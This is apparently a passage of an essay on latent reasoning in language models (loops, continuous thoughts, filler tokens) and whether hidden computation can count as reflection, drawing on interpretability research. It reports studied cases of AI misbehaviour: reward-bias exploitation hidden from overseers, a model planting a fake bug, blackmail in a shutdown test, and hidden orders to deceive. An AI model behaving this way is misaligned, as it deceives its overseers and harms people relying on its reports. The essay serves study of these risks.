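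Filler tokens, like a longer input, make a transformer's computation wider but not deeper. A 32-layer transformer given 500 filler tokens still has a serial depth of about 32 layer-steps. If it generates 500 tokens of its own instead, the maximum serial depth is about 500 times higher, so filler can't do everything that a chain of thought can.

Networks don't always use the space, either. Balesni and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers trained models to use filler in place of written reasoning. The training worked only with a particular mixture of examples.

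This complicates the comparison between a model that refuses at once and one that writes out its misgivings first. If the second model refuses misleading requests more reliably, the improvement might come from the content of the misgivings, from feeding intermediate results back into the first layer, or just from the extra token positions. An experimenter could test the last possibility by replacing the 80 tokens of misgivings with the numbers from 1 to 80 and counting how many of the extra refusals remain.

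## Reasoning in loops and continuous states

Filler tokens give a transformer more positions to compute in but don't add layers. Two designs add depth without having the model write anything: the looped transformer, as in version C of the reference letter, and the continuous-thought model, which feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of producing a token. Both count as latent reasoning and feed a network's results back into it, so people often confuse them. But they feed them back in different ways, which affects how much silent deliberation each design could support.

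### Two routes back to the first layer

Write h(i, ℓ) again for the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ, in a network with L layers. A looped transformer takes the output of a block of layers and puts it back into the start of that block, at the same position. If the block has m layers and runs k times, the first run is already part of the L layers, and each further run adds m steps:

depth = L + (k − 1)m

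Suppose the 32-layer network that has to answer the manager runs its middle 16 layers four times. It then performs 32 + 3 × 16 = 80 layer-steps before it outputs "No", compared with 32 without looping.

At the next token, the network starts again from layer 1. Like any transformer, it can use what it computed at earlier tokens only through attention and the written token. Raschka, who writes about language model design, contrasts this with older recurrent neural networks, which carry a hidden state forward from each word to the next. The limit of 80 steps between tokens therefore stays the same however long the manager's request is.

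In a continuous-thought model, the last hidden state becomes the next input, so that h(i + 1, 0) = h(i, L). Each of these states takes up its own position, and the network runs all its layers on it. The network needs c passes to produce c thoughts and one more to produce the answer, so its depth is roughly (c + 1)L. With six thoughts, the 32-layer network gets 7 × 32 = 224 layer-steps. It would have to run its middle 16 layers 13 times to match that by repeating them.

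The thoughts also accumulate, so the fifth can attend to the first four. A loop, by contrast, keeps revising the hidden state at one position and can build only on what remains in it.

Some designs feed a model's hidden state back into it while it also writes. Raschka describes *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), in which the next input mixes the last hidden state with the token the model has just written. Before the model was trained to follow instructions, this design shortened its written reasoning on a mathematics test without lowering its accuracy, but the shortening disappeared after that training.

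### Huginn, Ouro and what loops are good for

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) introduced Huginn, the best-known model whose number of loops can be increased at run time. Huginn has only eight layers. Two run once at the start, four run in a loop, and two run once at the end. Each pass through the loop also receives the output of the first two layers, so the network keeps access to its input.

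Each time the researchers ran the block in training, they drew the number of loops at random, with an average of 32. The Decoder's *Huginn* gives the range as 1 to 64. Whoever runs the finished model chooses the number of loops. With 32 loops, its depth is 8 + 31 × 4 = 132 layer-steps, and with 64 it is 260. According to Raschka, the model's score on a test of everyday common sense levels off after about eight loops, but its scores on school mathematics and programming improve with more.

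An operator can therefore give Huginn more silent computation without retraining it. The network had occasionally run that many loops during training, so this is not a large departure from how it was trained.

ByteDance's Ouro runs all 48 of its layers four times. A learned gate is supposed to stop it early on easy tokens, but Raschka notes that the released code computes all four passes anyway. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) had Ouro judge whether pairs of questions meant the same thing, and decoded its answer after each pass. The answer often changed between passes, which suggests that the later passes don't just repeat a decision already made. However, a network that was only sharpening a vague first guess would show the same pattern.

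The table applies the formula to these two models and three others.

| Model | Layers | Layers that repeat | Times they run | Depth in layer-steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 24 | 12 | 3 | 48 |
| GLM-5.4 | 78 | 28 | 2 | 106 |
| Huginn | 8 | 4 | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 48 | 4 | 192 |

Huginn and Ouro are small research models, and GLM-5.4 is a commercial flagship with roughly 200 times as many parameters as Huginn, so depth is a poor guide to ability. Extra loops aren't always worthwhile, either. Nanbeige's developers found that using more than two passes brought small gains and made training slower and less stable.

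Looping seems to improve a network's reasoning more than its knowledge. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* reports an experiment by Frey and colleagues, who let each layer of a 12-layer network repeat up to three times. The looped network's mathematics score rose by 22 percent, but it barely improved on questions about social situations or physical intuition. It also did 6.4 percent better on mathematics than an ordinary 36-layer network that needed the same amount of computing. Raschka describes a similar finding in *Beyond Parameters* (2025), where looping improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much information a network could memorize.

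A looped network does not necessarily reflect, even though "loop" suggests someone going over a thought again. A 32-layer network that runs all its layers twice takes as many steps as a 64-layer network that runs once, and the 64-layer network's depth is no reason to say that it starts reconsidering at layer 33. The second run uses the same weights as the first but works on a different hidden state, so it can do something quite different. Whether it appraises anything from the first run depends on what the network has learned. The same is true of whether later layers appraise the work of earlier ones in a network without loops.

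### Training a model to leave out its steps

A model can also learn to reason silently without a change to its design. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) started with models that wrote out their steps and gradually removed those steps during training. For example, if a shop has 3 boxes of 12 eggs and 5 eggs break, a model would first write 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 5 = 31 to find how many are left, and later learn to answer without writing those steps.

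1. The model learns to write "3 × 12 = 36", then "36 − 5 = 31", then the answer.
2. The researchers delete the beginning of the written reasoning from the training examples, a little at a time. Before long the model has to start with "36 − 5 = 31", so it must get 36 without writing the multiplication.
3. They continue until nothing is left but the answer, 31.

A 12-layer version of GPT-2 trained in this way could multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy. With ordinary training, the same network couldn't multiply numbers longer than four digits. A larger model, Mistral 7B, solved just over half of a set of school mathematics problems without writing any steps.

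The finished network has the same 12 layers it started with and no loops or continuous thoughts, so the gradual training must have taught it to use those layers in a way that ordinary training does not. It does get some help from writing the answer one digit at a time, since the product of two nine-digit numbers can have 18 digits. The schedule resembles Vygotsky's account of how children's speech becomes silent, except that here the researchers decide what to leave out.

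Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) used the same schedule to train Coconut, a continuous-thought model, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They replaced each written step they removed with one or two continuous thoughts. Coconut was also a version of GPT-2 and ended up with six thoughts on both tasks below, giving it a depth of about 7 × 12 = 84 layer-steps. The logic puzzles state which made-up categories belong to which others and ask which of two categories something falls into, so guessing scores about 50 percent.

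| Training | School mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Steps removed gradually, nothing in their place | 30.0% | 98.2% |
| Steps removed gradually, continuous thoughts in their place | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Continuous thoughts without the gradual schedule | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Coconut is best known for beating written reasoning on the logic puzzles by almost 20 points. But the model with no continuous thoughts did equally well on them, and Coconut lost its whole advantage when the researchers dropped the training schedule. The gain on those puzzles therefore seems to come from the schedule rather than the fed-back states. In mathematics, the continuous thoughts may have added about four points, though they still fell well short of written steps.

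### Several branches in one state

Hao and colleagues did, however, use the logic puzzles to argue that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once. To solve a puzzle, the model has to find a chain of categories from the thing in question to one of the two answers, and the right branch isn't clear at first. They interrupted Coconut after one or two thoughts, made it continue in words, and looked at the probability it gave each possible next category. The probability was spread over several branches after one thought and concentrated on fewer after two. They compared this to a search that explores all the branches in parallel and drops the unpromising ones.

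*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), by Zhu, Hao and colleagues, shows how a model could use continuous thoughts to solve a problem about one-way roads between towns. Suppose roads lead from Ashby to Barton and Corley. A model that writes its steps has to name one of these towns next, and may need to come back later for the other. A continuous thought can be a sum of the patterns for both. The next thought can then be a sum of the patterns for every town within two roads of Ashby, and each later thought can extend the search by one more road.

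Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the problem in D continuous thoughts, where D is the largest number of roads in any shortest route between two connected towns. The smallest number of written steps then known to be enough grew with the square of the number of towns. For 100 towns that are never more than eight roads apart, that means eight thoughts compared with on the order of 10,000 tokens. Nobody has shown that written reasoning needs that many, and a sensible person working on paper would use fewer.

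The proof concerns weights the researchers chose by hand. But when they trained a small network on such problems, its thoughts also resembled the patterns for reachable towns more than those for unreachable ones. This is better evidence for parallel search than Coconut's spread of probabilities, because any network that is uncertain about the next step will spread its probabilities.

### Do the silent steps do any work?

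*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) tests whether intermediate results can be read from the hidden states of a continuous-thought model called CODI, and whether the model uses them, since a result can be readable without being used. During training, CODI learns to solve each problem in two ways, with written steps and with six continuous thoughts. The training also pushes its hidden state just before the silent answer to match its state after the written steps.

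The task is a chain of sums. The model receives a list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. It starts with s₁ = x₁ and repeatedly computes

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1,

keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the list 7, 3, 4, the intermediate result s₂ is 7 × 3 + 1 = 22. The answer s₃ is 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves a remainder of 39. There is no way to get to the end of such a chain without the number in the middle, or at least without some information about it.

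With lists of three numbers, Liang and Pan could decode s₂ from all six thoughts. To test which states affected the answer, they gave the network a list with the wrong second number, which made it answer wrongly, and copied in hidden states from a run with the right list, one position at a time. Copying a state at the marker just before the first thought could restore every correct answer. Copying at the first thought restored about 80 percent, and at the second about 70 percent. Copying at the later thoughts restored none, even though s₂ was still clearly decodable there.

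The network had therefore finished the computation by about the second thought, and the later thoughts seem to have held a number that no longer affected the answer. This conclusion is slightly tentative, because copying one state at a time can miss information that several positions share. Still, it is a warning for anyone who hopes to find a model's misgivings in its hidden states, because a state from which one can decode "poor reason to mislead someone" might also have no effect on the output.

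The network instead copied the third number more or less directly to the place where it produced the answer, and combined it there with s₂. So even in this simple case, the thoughts didn't contain the whole calculation.

The step-by-step pattern did not hold for longer lists. CODI still formed both intermediate results on three-hop problems, but with four or more hops, Liang and Pan could usually decode only the last one or two, as though the network had skipped the early steps.

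They attribute this to the choice of 50 as the divisor. If the network starts from a number s and the multipliers are 10 and then 5, the first step gives 10s + 1 and the second gives 5 × (10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6. Dividing by 50 then leaves a remainder of 6 whatever s is, so a network can ignore s and still be right. Multipliers that share a factor with 50 often lose information in this way, and a network can do fairly well by using mainly the end of the list. With a prime divisor, multiplying by anything except zero loses no information. When Liang and Pan switched to one, CODI's accuracy fell and they could no longer decode its intermediate results.

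CODI had only three layers in this study, so its failure is weak evidence about what a large model could learn. But studies of larger or different models have also had negative results. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that altering Coconut's continuous thoughts had little effect on its answers, while altering written steps did affect answers. They also found that the model relied on accidental patterns in the test questions.

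Looped models may be no easier to read. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu and colleagues (2025) tracked the results of arithmetic problems through Huginn's loops. They found little sign that the intermediate result became prominent before the final answer, as it should if the loops worked like written steps. What they could read also depended heavily on which of the four repeating layers they examined and on the decoding method. The Decoder reports that Geiping and colleagues had seen Huginn's hidden states move in circles while it worked on mathematical problems. This is evidence of an orderly process, though it may not be one that a sentence could express.

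### The commercial models

Looping moved from research models to commercial ones during 2026. Just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the report likened the design to Huginn's. If the comparison is accurate, Astra can pass hidden states from one position to the next only in the ways that ordinary transformers can.

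OpenAI hasn't confirmed that Astra uses loops. Jakub Pachocki, responding to what he called confused reporting, said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That could be true with or without loops. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (a made-up figure), Astra could be an ordinary network with 150 layers, or a 60-layer network that runs 30 of its layers four times (60 + 3 × 30 = 150). Raschka thinks that Astra very likely does loop, but that better training explains most of its success.

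If Pachocki's figure covers everything Astra computes between one written token and the next, it rules out some possibilities. A model that went through ten continuous thoughts before each written token would be about 11 times as deep as the same network without them.

OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4, so outsiders know a ratio but not the depth. They also don't know how many loops Astra runs, if it runs any, or how many it ran in training. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that Astra's depth could be adjustable, with OpenAI keeping it low for now. He asked whether OpenAI could easily run the model at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether doing so would improve its performance.

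More is known about Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines released on November 20, 2026. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the model runs its middle layers three times for every token. The Russian news report *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026) adds that the company built a research version with an adjustable number of loops. Going from one loop to three raised the research version's no-chain-of-thought time horizon from 16 to 37 seconds. On a test of logical operations that must be done in order, it kept improving up to ten loops, although it had never run more than five in training. If these company-reported figures hold up, Greenblatt's dial is a realistic possibility, at least over a modest range.

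The same figures suggest that repeating layers in a loop lengthens the horizon less than adding new ones. If the research version has the same layout as the released model, running three loops instead of one raised its layer-steps from 24 to 48 and a little more than doubled its horizon. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double its horizon. At that rate, doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times as long. The estimate is shaky, as the post notes, but it would make sense for new layers to help more, because they also add weights.

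Z.ai, a Chinese company, announced GLM-5.4 three days after Inkling. The company took an existing 78-layer model and trained it further, so that layers 27 to 54 run twice and the rest run once (Maier, *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, 2026). Z.ai describes the repeated layers as "refining the hidden states from the previous pass" (quoted in Willison, *GLM-5.4*, 2026).

At first, the numbers in the hidden states grew with each pass, and the last 24 layers received inputs unlike any they had processed before. To fix this, Z.ai added a gate that controls how much of each pass's result goes into the hidden state. After training, the first pass made limited changes, though larger ones on difficult tokens, and the second made its changes in full. The gate only scales numbers up or down, and Z.ai's description doesn't show that the second pass evaluates what the first one did, so calling the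 two passes a draft and a decision would go beyond the evidence.

Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, is comparable to models with two or three trillion. Maier points out that the company published no benchmark scores for it and outsiders can't examine the weights yet. The best evidence comes from two smaller models with 30 billion parameters each, only one of them looped. The looped model, which had about 10 percent more training computation, scored higher on all five benchmarks, including 30 percent against 19 percent on competition mathematics, and wrote between 2 and about 15 percent less.

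Z.ai takes the shorter answers as a sign that some of the reasoning has moved from the text into the loop. That may be right, but Maier notes that the extra training could have had other effects. Raschka gives a simpler explanation for shorter reasoning in general: a more capable model makes fewer mistakes that it has to correct. Z.ai also says that GLM-5.4 tends to get stuck in long stretches of written reflection and self-correction, so a second pass through 28 layers has evidently not replaced written reasoning.

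### What writing supplies

Writing does at least four things for a model, and it is possible to have some of them without the others.

Writing out reasoning steps adds serial depth, because each written token sends a result back to the first layer. Loops and continuous thoughts also add serial depth, but training a model to answer without the written steps does not.

Writing also provides memory. A token stays in the text, and the hidden states at its position stay available to later layers. Each continuous thought also leaves a position behind. Loops add no new positions, though they can store extra records at existing ones for use in processing later tokens. In Nanbeige, each pass keeps a full set of its own records, and the model did worse when its developers made the passes share them. GLM-5.4's second pass mostly reuses the first pass's records and keeps its own for only the latest 128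 tokens. If the model worked out something about the manager's motives in its second pass, the repeated layers could access that directly for roughly the next hundred words. After that, they would depend on what had reached other parts of the network.

Writing a token also commits the model to one discrete option, because the program discards the alternatives and everything that follows has to start from that choice, even if only to take it back. A continuous thought doesn't require such a choice, so it can carry several branches of a search. Looped models don't have to choose before producing a token either, though both kinds of network may still settle on an answer. A simple decoder could identify s₂ from CODI's continuous thoughts almost every time, and Huginn, a looped model, can stop looping once another pass no longer changes its prediction much.

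Finally, anyone who knows the language can read what a model writes. Its written reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached its answer, but people can check it against the facts and argue with it. Hidden states have no such public meaning. Researchers decoded s₂ because they already knew which number to look for, and they needed an intervention to find out that four of the six thoughts containing it seemed to have no effect.

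| What happens before the answer | Serial depth | Memory | Commitment to one option | Public legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | Grows with each token | Yes | Yes, at every token | Yes |
| Nothing, after training that removed the steps | No gain | No gain | Optional | No |
| Loops | Grows with each loop | A little, depending on the design | Optional | No |
| Continuous thoughts | Grows with each thought | Yes | Optional | No |

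In all these designs, the model commits itself to refusing when it produces the word "No", but it may not have committed itself to a reason. A model that writes "I would only be agreeing because he wants me to" has singled out one consideration, and its later reasoning has to continue from that sentence. A looped model could reach the same refusal without ever settling which consideration it is acting on, because that one, the three safety violations and a trained aversion to the phrase "safety violation" could all contribute to its hidden state.

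## Whether silent computation can amount to reflection

A network that silently works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas has combined two facts about the world. To reflect on its wish to please, it would have to register something about itself and endorse or reject it. Experiments on multi-hop reasoning, looped networks and continuous thoughts don't test for that. Other experiments come closer, but how close depends on what a silent process would have to do to count as reflection.

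### Four conditions

The philosophers discussed earlier don't say how to recognize reflection in a system that writes nothing down. The conditions below are a proposal based on what their theories require of people.

- Ownership: a hidden state represents an inclination as the system's own. It isn't enough to have the inclination, or to represent the manager's hope for a yes.
- Appraisal: the network compares the inclination with a standard, such as that a wish to please is a poor reason to mislead someone, and reaches a verdict that depends on both.
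- Effect: the verdict changes or sustains what the system goes on to do.
- Stability: the verdict stays the same when only the wording changes, and changes when the relevant facts do. (A model that refuses every request containing the word "letter" would be stable in a useless way.)

Few theories need all four.

| Account | Ownership | Appraisal | Effect | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt in 1971 | Yes | Wanting or not wanting the desire is enough | No, the volition can lose | No |
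| Frankfurt from 1992 | Some understanding of one's own state | No | No | Partly, since the person has no tendency to change |
| Korsgaard | Yes | Yes, by testing whether the impulse is a reason | Usually, though she allows for weakness | Yes, the verdict must generalize |
| Bratman | Yes | The policy must settle how much the desire counts | Yes, it must guide decisions | Yes |
| Lewis | Yes | Wanting to have the desire is enough | No | Only under ideal conditions |

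The effect condition may look too strict, because Frankfurt's smoker, Sharon, rejects her desire to smoke even while she gives in to it. But an observer who couldn't question her would need some sign of the rejection, such as regret or a hidden packet of cigarettes. The same caution applies to hidden states, because a result that can be read from them may have no effect, as in the small network that computed chains of sums.

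### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure which hidden states are verbalizable and applied it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

1. They calculate how a small change in the hidden state at position i and layer ℓ would change the final hidden state at that position and at every later position j.
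2. They average the result over positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts:

   J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(j, L) / ∂h(i, ℓ), for j ≥ i

3. They multiply a hidden state by J(ℓ) and apply the step that normally turns the last hidden state into scores for tokens. This gives a ranked list of words that the state would, in an average context, dispose the model to say sooner or later.

The averaging removes effects specific to one text. The words on the list often appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider". Swapping the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

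These verbalizable patterns make up less than a tenth of the variation in the hidden states. Even so, the model depends on them for some tasks but not others. In one test, Sonnet read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this division to the one between planning where to shop and adjusting one's posture.

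Gurnee and colleagues connect their findings with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes available for reasoning and report when the brain broadcasts it from a shared, limited store to many specialized systems. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop the theory. Their *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* distinguishes this availability from self-monitoring, a system's ability to gather information about itself and reason with it. They find clear signs of availability in Claude but only "preliminary signatures" of self-monitoring, which reflection requires.

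In the same collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept that some states are specially available, but they aren't yet convinced that these states form a single stream with shared mechanisms. This matters for reflection because appraising an inclination requires comparing it with a standard. If separate mechanisms handled information about the model's inclinations and information about honesty, the model could report both without comparing them.

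The method is also biased toward silent states that are close to words. Its list can contain only tokens, so it would miss an appraisal in any other format.

### Recognizing an inclination as its own

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) planted states in models and asked whether they noticed.

1. Lindsey recorded the hidden states just before a model answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words. What remained was a pattern for bread.
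2. The prompt told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it. It then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about.
3. Lindsey added the pattern to the hidden states while the model answered.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injecting the patterns during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't produce more "yes" answers, so a general bias toward "yes" probably doesn't explain the result.

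An injected pattern for bread could make the model say "bread". But to say that it has detected something before naming it, the model seems to need a further state about that pattern. Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have found that further state. The result also depends on the prompt. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested awareness of the injection in two of 50 trials.

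Later work makes the ability look more reliable but less informative. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) reports no false alarms across varied prompts, and finds that the ability is strongest when a model is playing the assistant it learned to be in later training. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The models often detected that something was wrong but could not identify it, and guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". A woman who can tell that something is affecting her judgment, but not whether it is envy or hunger, can't yet reject her envy.

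Another of Lindsey's experiments tests ownership more directly. The model reads a sentence and has to say the first word that comes to mind, but the researcher fills in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When asked whether it meant to say that, the model usually calls it an accident. If Lindsey injected the pattern for bread before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 more often claimed that it had meant it, and made up a reason. Injecting the pattern afterwards had no similar effect. So the model seems to use its earlier hidden states to tell its own words from words someone else inserted. This is decent evidence that a network can treat something as its own, but recognizing a word it was about to say is much simpler than recognizing a motive.

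The nearest thing to a wish to please comes from a model that Marks and colleagues deliberately trained to exploit the biases of the automated judges that score a model's replies during training. The model learned, for instance, that the judges gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, and it learned to hide what it was doing. When Gurnee and colleagues examined its hidden states at the start of its replies, they found "reward" and "bias" among words like "assistant" and "ai", even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. "Reward" and "bias" never appeared in the hidden states of a comparison model without the hidden aim.

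The list doesn't show how its words are related, so they could come from the thought "I am an assistant that wants to exploit biases in the reward" or from a stored fact about biased judges. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also cite a finding by Sofroniew and colleagues that a model used the same internal directions for an emotion whether it belonged to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. A pattern for eagerness to please might therefore not show whether the model or the manager is eager.

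Models have become much better at answering questions about other people's beliefs without written reasoning. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra answered 99 percent of 4,500 false-belief questions correctly this way, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.5, though the test conditions differed slightly. Bermúdez holds that attributing thoughts to others requires language, so Astra's score counts against any version of his view that extends to unconscious processes. But stories in which someone moves a hidden object are common in psychology texts, and a network could learn simply to pick the place where the object was when the character left. Even if Astra does represent the character's belief, it hasn't represented an inclination of its own, let alone appraised one.

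### Signs of silent appraisal

Networks can assess a situation without putting the assessment into words. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet a message from someone whose pain had gone after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. While the model was still reading, the words it was ready to output included "unsafe" and "dangerous". When the dose was 1,000 milligrams, they included "safe" and "safely". In the base model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, only words like "pain" appeared. The post-trained model was assessing the dose, and noticing that a letter would mislead the next employer would be the same sort of assessment.

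In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet which of two outcomes it preferred when there was no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then started its reply with the option it had *not* preferred. Right after the words "Option A" or "Option B", the word "BUT", in capitals, became prominent in the hidden states. It was much weaker when they filled in the preferred option, a factual error, or a choice that was wrong for some other person. It was also much weaker in the base model.

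The model did not state this objection. In 88 percent of cases it then argued for the option it had disfavored, though it argued for the filled-in answer only 3 percent of the time when that answer was a factual error or wrong for the other person. "BUT" may be a silent protest, or it may only be a readiness to continue with "but". Either way, it is directed at an answer that someone else supplied, not at one of the model's own inclinations.

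Thought suppression comes closer to appraisal of the model's own states. Sonnet had to copy out a sentence without thinking about, say, the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept nearly always turned up in its hidden states anyway, and so did some unflattering words:

| Words in the hidden states | Told not to think of it, post-trained model | Told not to think of it, base model | Told to think of it, either model |
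|---|---|---|---|
| Words beginning with "fail" | 93% of trials | 17% | Never |
| "Damn" | 82% | 30% | Never |

The obvious reading is that the model registers a thought of its own, compares it with the instruction and finds that it has failed. Dehaene and Naccache count this as something like error monitoring. Gurnee and colleagues are rightly more cautious, since they haven't shown that the failure causes these words. An order not to think of something might bring failure to mind by itself, as "don't drop the tray" does. The best check would be to compare failed trials with successful ones, but there were hardly any successes because the concept appeared in nearly every trial.

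Sometimes the apparent appraisal accompanies an action. In a test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant a fake one. "Panic" showed up at the comma where it switched to this plan, and "fake" showed up on the verb "add", before it had written anything about deception. "Fake" then stayed prominent while the model wavered between planting the bug and making another honest attempt. A single case can't show whether "fake" described the planned bug or expressed disapproval of the plan.

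### From a silent verdict to what the model does

If those states have no effect, it doesn't much matter how we translate them. The best evidence that such states can have an effect comes from a training method that Gurnee and colleagues call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers interrupted unfinished tasks, drawn from 10,000 starting prompts, with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, wrote reflections in response, with its prompt including principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and trained Haiku only to write those reflections. In later tests, they didn't ask Haiku to reflect, and it wrote no reflections.

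One test put Haiku in the position of an agent that had fabricated a bug and now had to report its progress. In the other, the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive, such as by overstating a client's legal risk to raise fees. Scores run from 0, for open honesty, to 1. To find out whether silent ethical content caused the improvement, the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" from the hidden states.

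| Average score for dishonesty | Before training | Before training, patterns removed | After training | After training, patterns removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden orders to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the fabricated bugs, removing the patterns undid nearly all of the improvement and had no effect on the untrained model, so general damage is a poor explanation. On the hidden orders, removing them undid only part of the improvement and also made the untrained model worse. So silent states that the model acquired by practicing written reflection can change what it does even when it writes none. This is strong evidence that the effect condition is met.

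It is much less clear that the silent computation meets the ownership and appraisal conditions. The active patterns represent honesty and ethics in general, so they could work as a reminder of the topic. A poster about honesty above someone's desk can similarly improve the reports they write without anyone examining a motive.

Tests of whether models detect that they are being tested have a similar limit. In one well-known scenario, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As Sonnet read the emails, Gurnee and colleagues found "leverage" and "blackmail" among the words it was ready to produce, but also "fake" and "fictional". Normally, the model wrote in its reasoning that this was a test in 71 percent of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180. When they removed the patterns for words like "fake", the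 model mentioned a test in 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized invented search results as fake but didn't mention them in its reply. The results claimed that Anthropic had closed one of its research teams. The words "fake", "injection" and "fraud" filled the model's hidden states. Its system card, the safety report published with the model, also discusses the episode.

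Recognizing a test is a judgment about the situation, so neither case is reflection. In a few of the blackmail runs, the model apparently refused because it took the emails for fiction, so those refusals were not evidence that it rejected blackmail. But in most of the altered runs, it still refused and gave ethical reasons in writing.

There is least evidence about stability. Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, describes how language models trained only to predict text will go back and forth between incompatible opinions if a user keeps telling them they are wrong, though he allows that this may not be true of newer systems. Haiku's improvement held across 100 different role-plays, which is encouraging, but an average doesn't show whether the model would judge a given scenario the same way if someone reworded it. Sonnet argued for the option it had disfavored, which suggests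 that a few words inserted into its response can be enough to displace a preference.

### Retrieving a verdict

A skeptic can explain nearly all of this without supposing that the network appraises anything. On this account, the network learned during training that misleading references are wrong, that flattery is a poor motive and that an assistant refuses politely, and it retrieves the verdict when the manager's request arrives. "Poor reason" may even appear in its hidden states along the way, much as "Texas" does before a model answers "Austin", but nothing in the network compares the wish to please with a standard and judges that it falls short.

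The usual causal interventions can't rule out that Haiku is retrieving a stored verdict, since retrieval has intermediate steps too. Removing "ethical" from its hidden states would disrupt its answers whether it was using the concept to judge its conduct or to find a stored response. Haiku may have learned the verdict during reflection training, since the researchers trained it to produce that verdict.

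An appraisal applies the current standard to an inclination, so if the standard changed, the verdict on the same inclination should change too. A retrieved verdict should stay the same, because it was settled before the case came up. The difference is one of degree, since anyone who applies a familiar principle to a new case retrieves the principle and works out what it implies for that case.

Retrieval may still be compatible with endorsement. Suppose Nora noticed years ago that she gives in to flattery, thought about it and resolved to ignore flattery at work. Today a client flatters her and she turns him down without deliberating. She retrieves her earlier verdict, but it would be strange to conclude that she doesn't endorse it. Bratman's self-governing policies work like this, and they would be little use if people had to reconsider them every time.

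Nora formed her policy by thinking about her own weakness, whereas developers chose the principles behind Haiku's. This difference in origin seems less important than it first looks, because many people take over their parents' attitude to flattery without examining it, and still hold it as their own if they would stand by it when the question came up. Bratman's requirements would again separate a model's policy from a blind habit. A stored link between "safety violation" and "No" would fail them, because it isn't about the wish to please.

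If endorsement is a standing state, a network that only retrieves could endorse a value, even though it wouldn't have reflected on this occasion. On Korsgaard's account, endorsement is an episode of testing an impulse, so the network wouldn't have endorsed anything.

### The two silent refusals

In version B of the reference letter, the model answers "No" at once. Measurements from Claude allow a very rough estimate of whether a single pass leaves room for an appraisal. In Sonnet 4.5, the verbalizable patterns made sense only from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the layers, which would be about 17 layers in a 32-layer network. When Opus 4.5 silently worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list about 71 percent of the way through, and 42 followed about 8 percentage points later, or two to three layers out of 32. At that pace, the four steps suggested earlier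 for an appraisal would take about ten layers, if registering an inclination is similar to doing arithmetic.

The Tylenol result suggests that the model can also assess a request while still reading it, so it could finish part of the work before it reaches the end of the manager's message.

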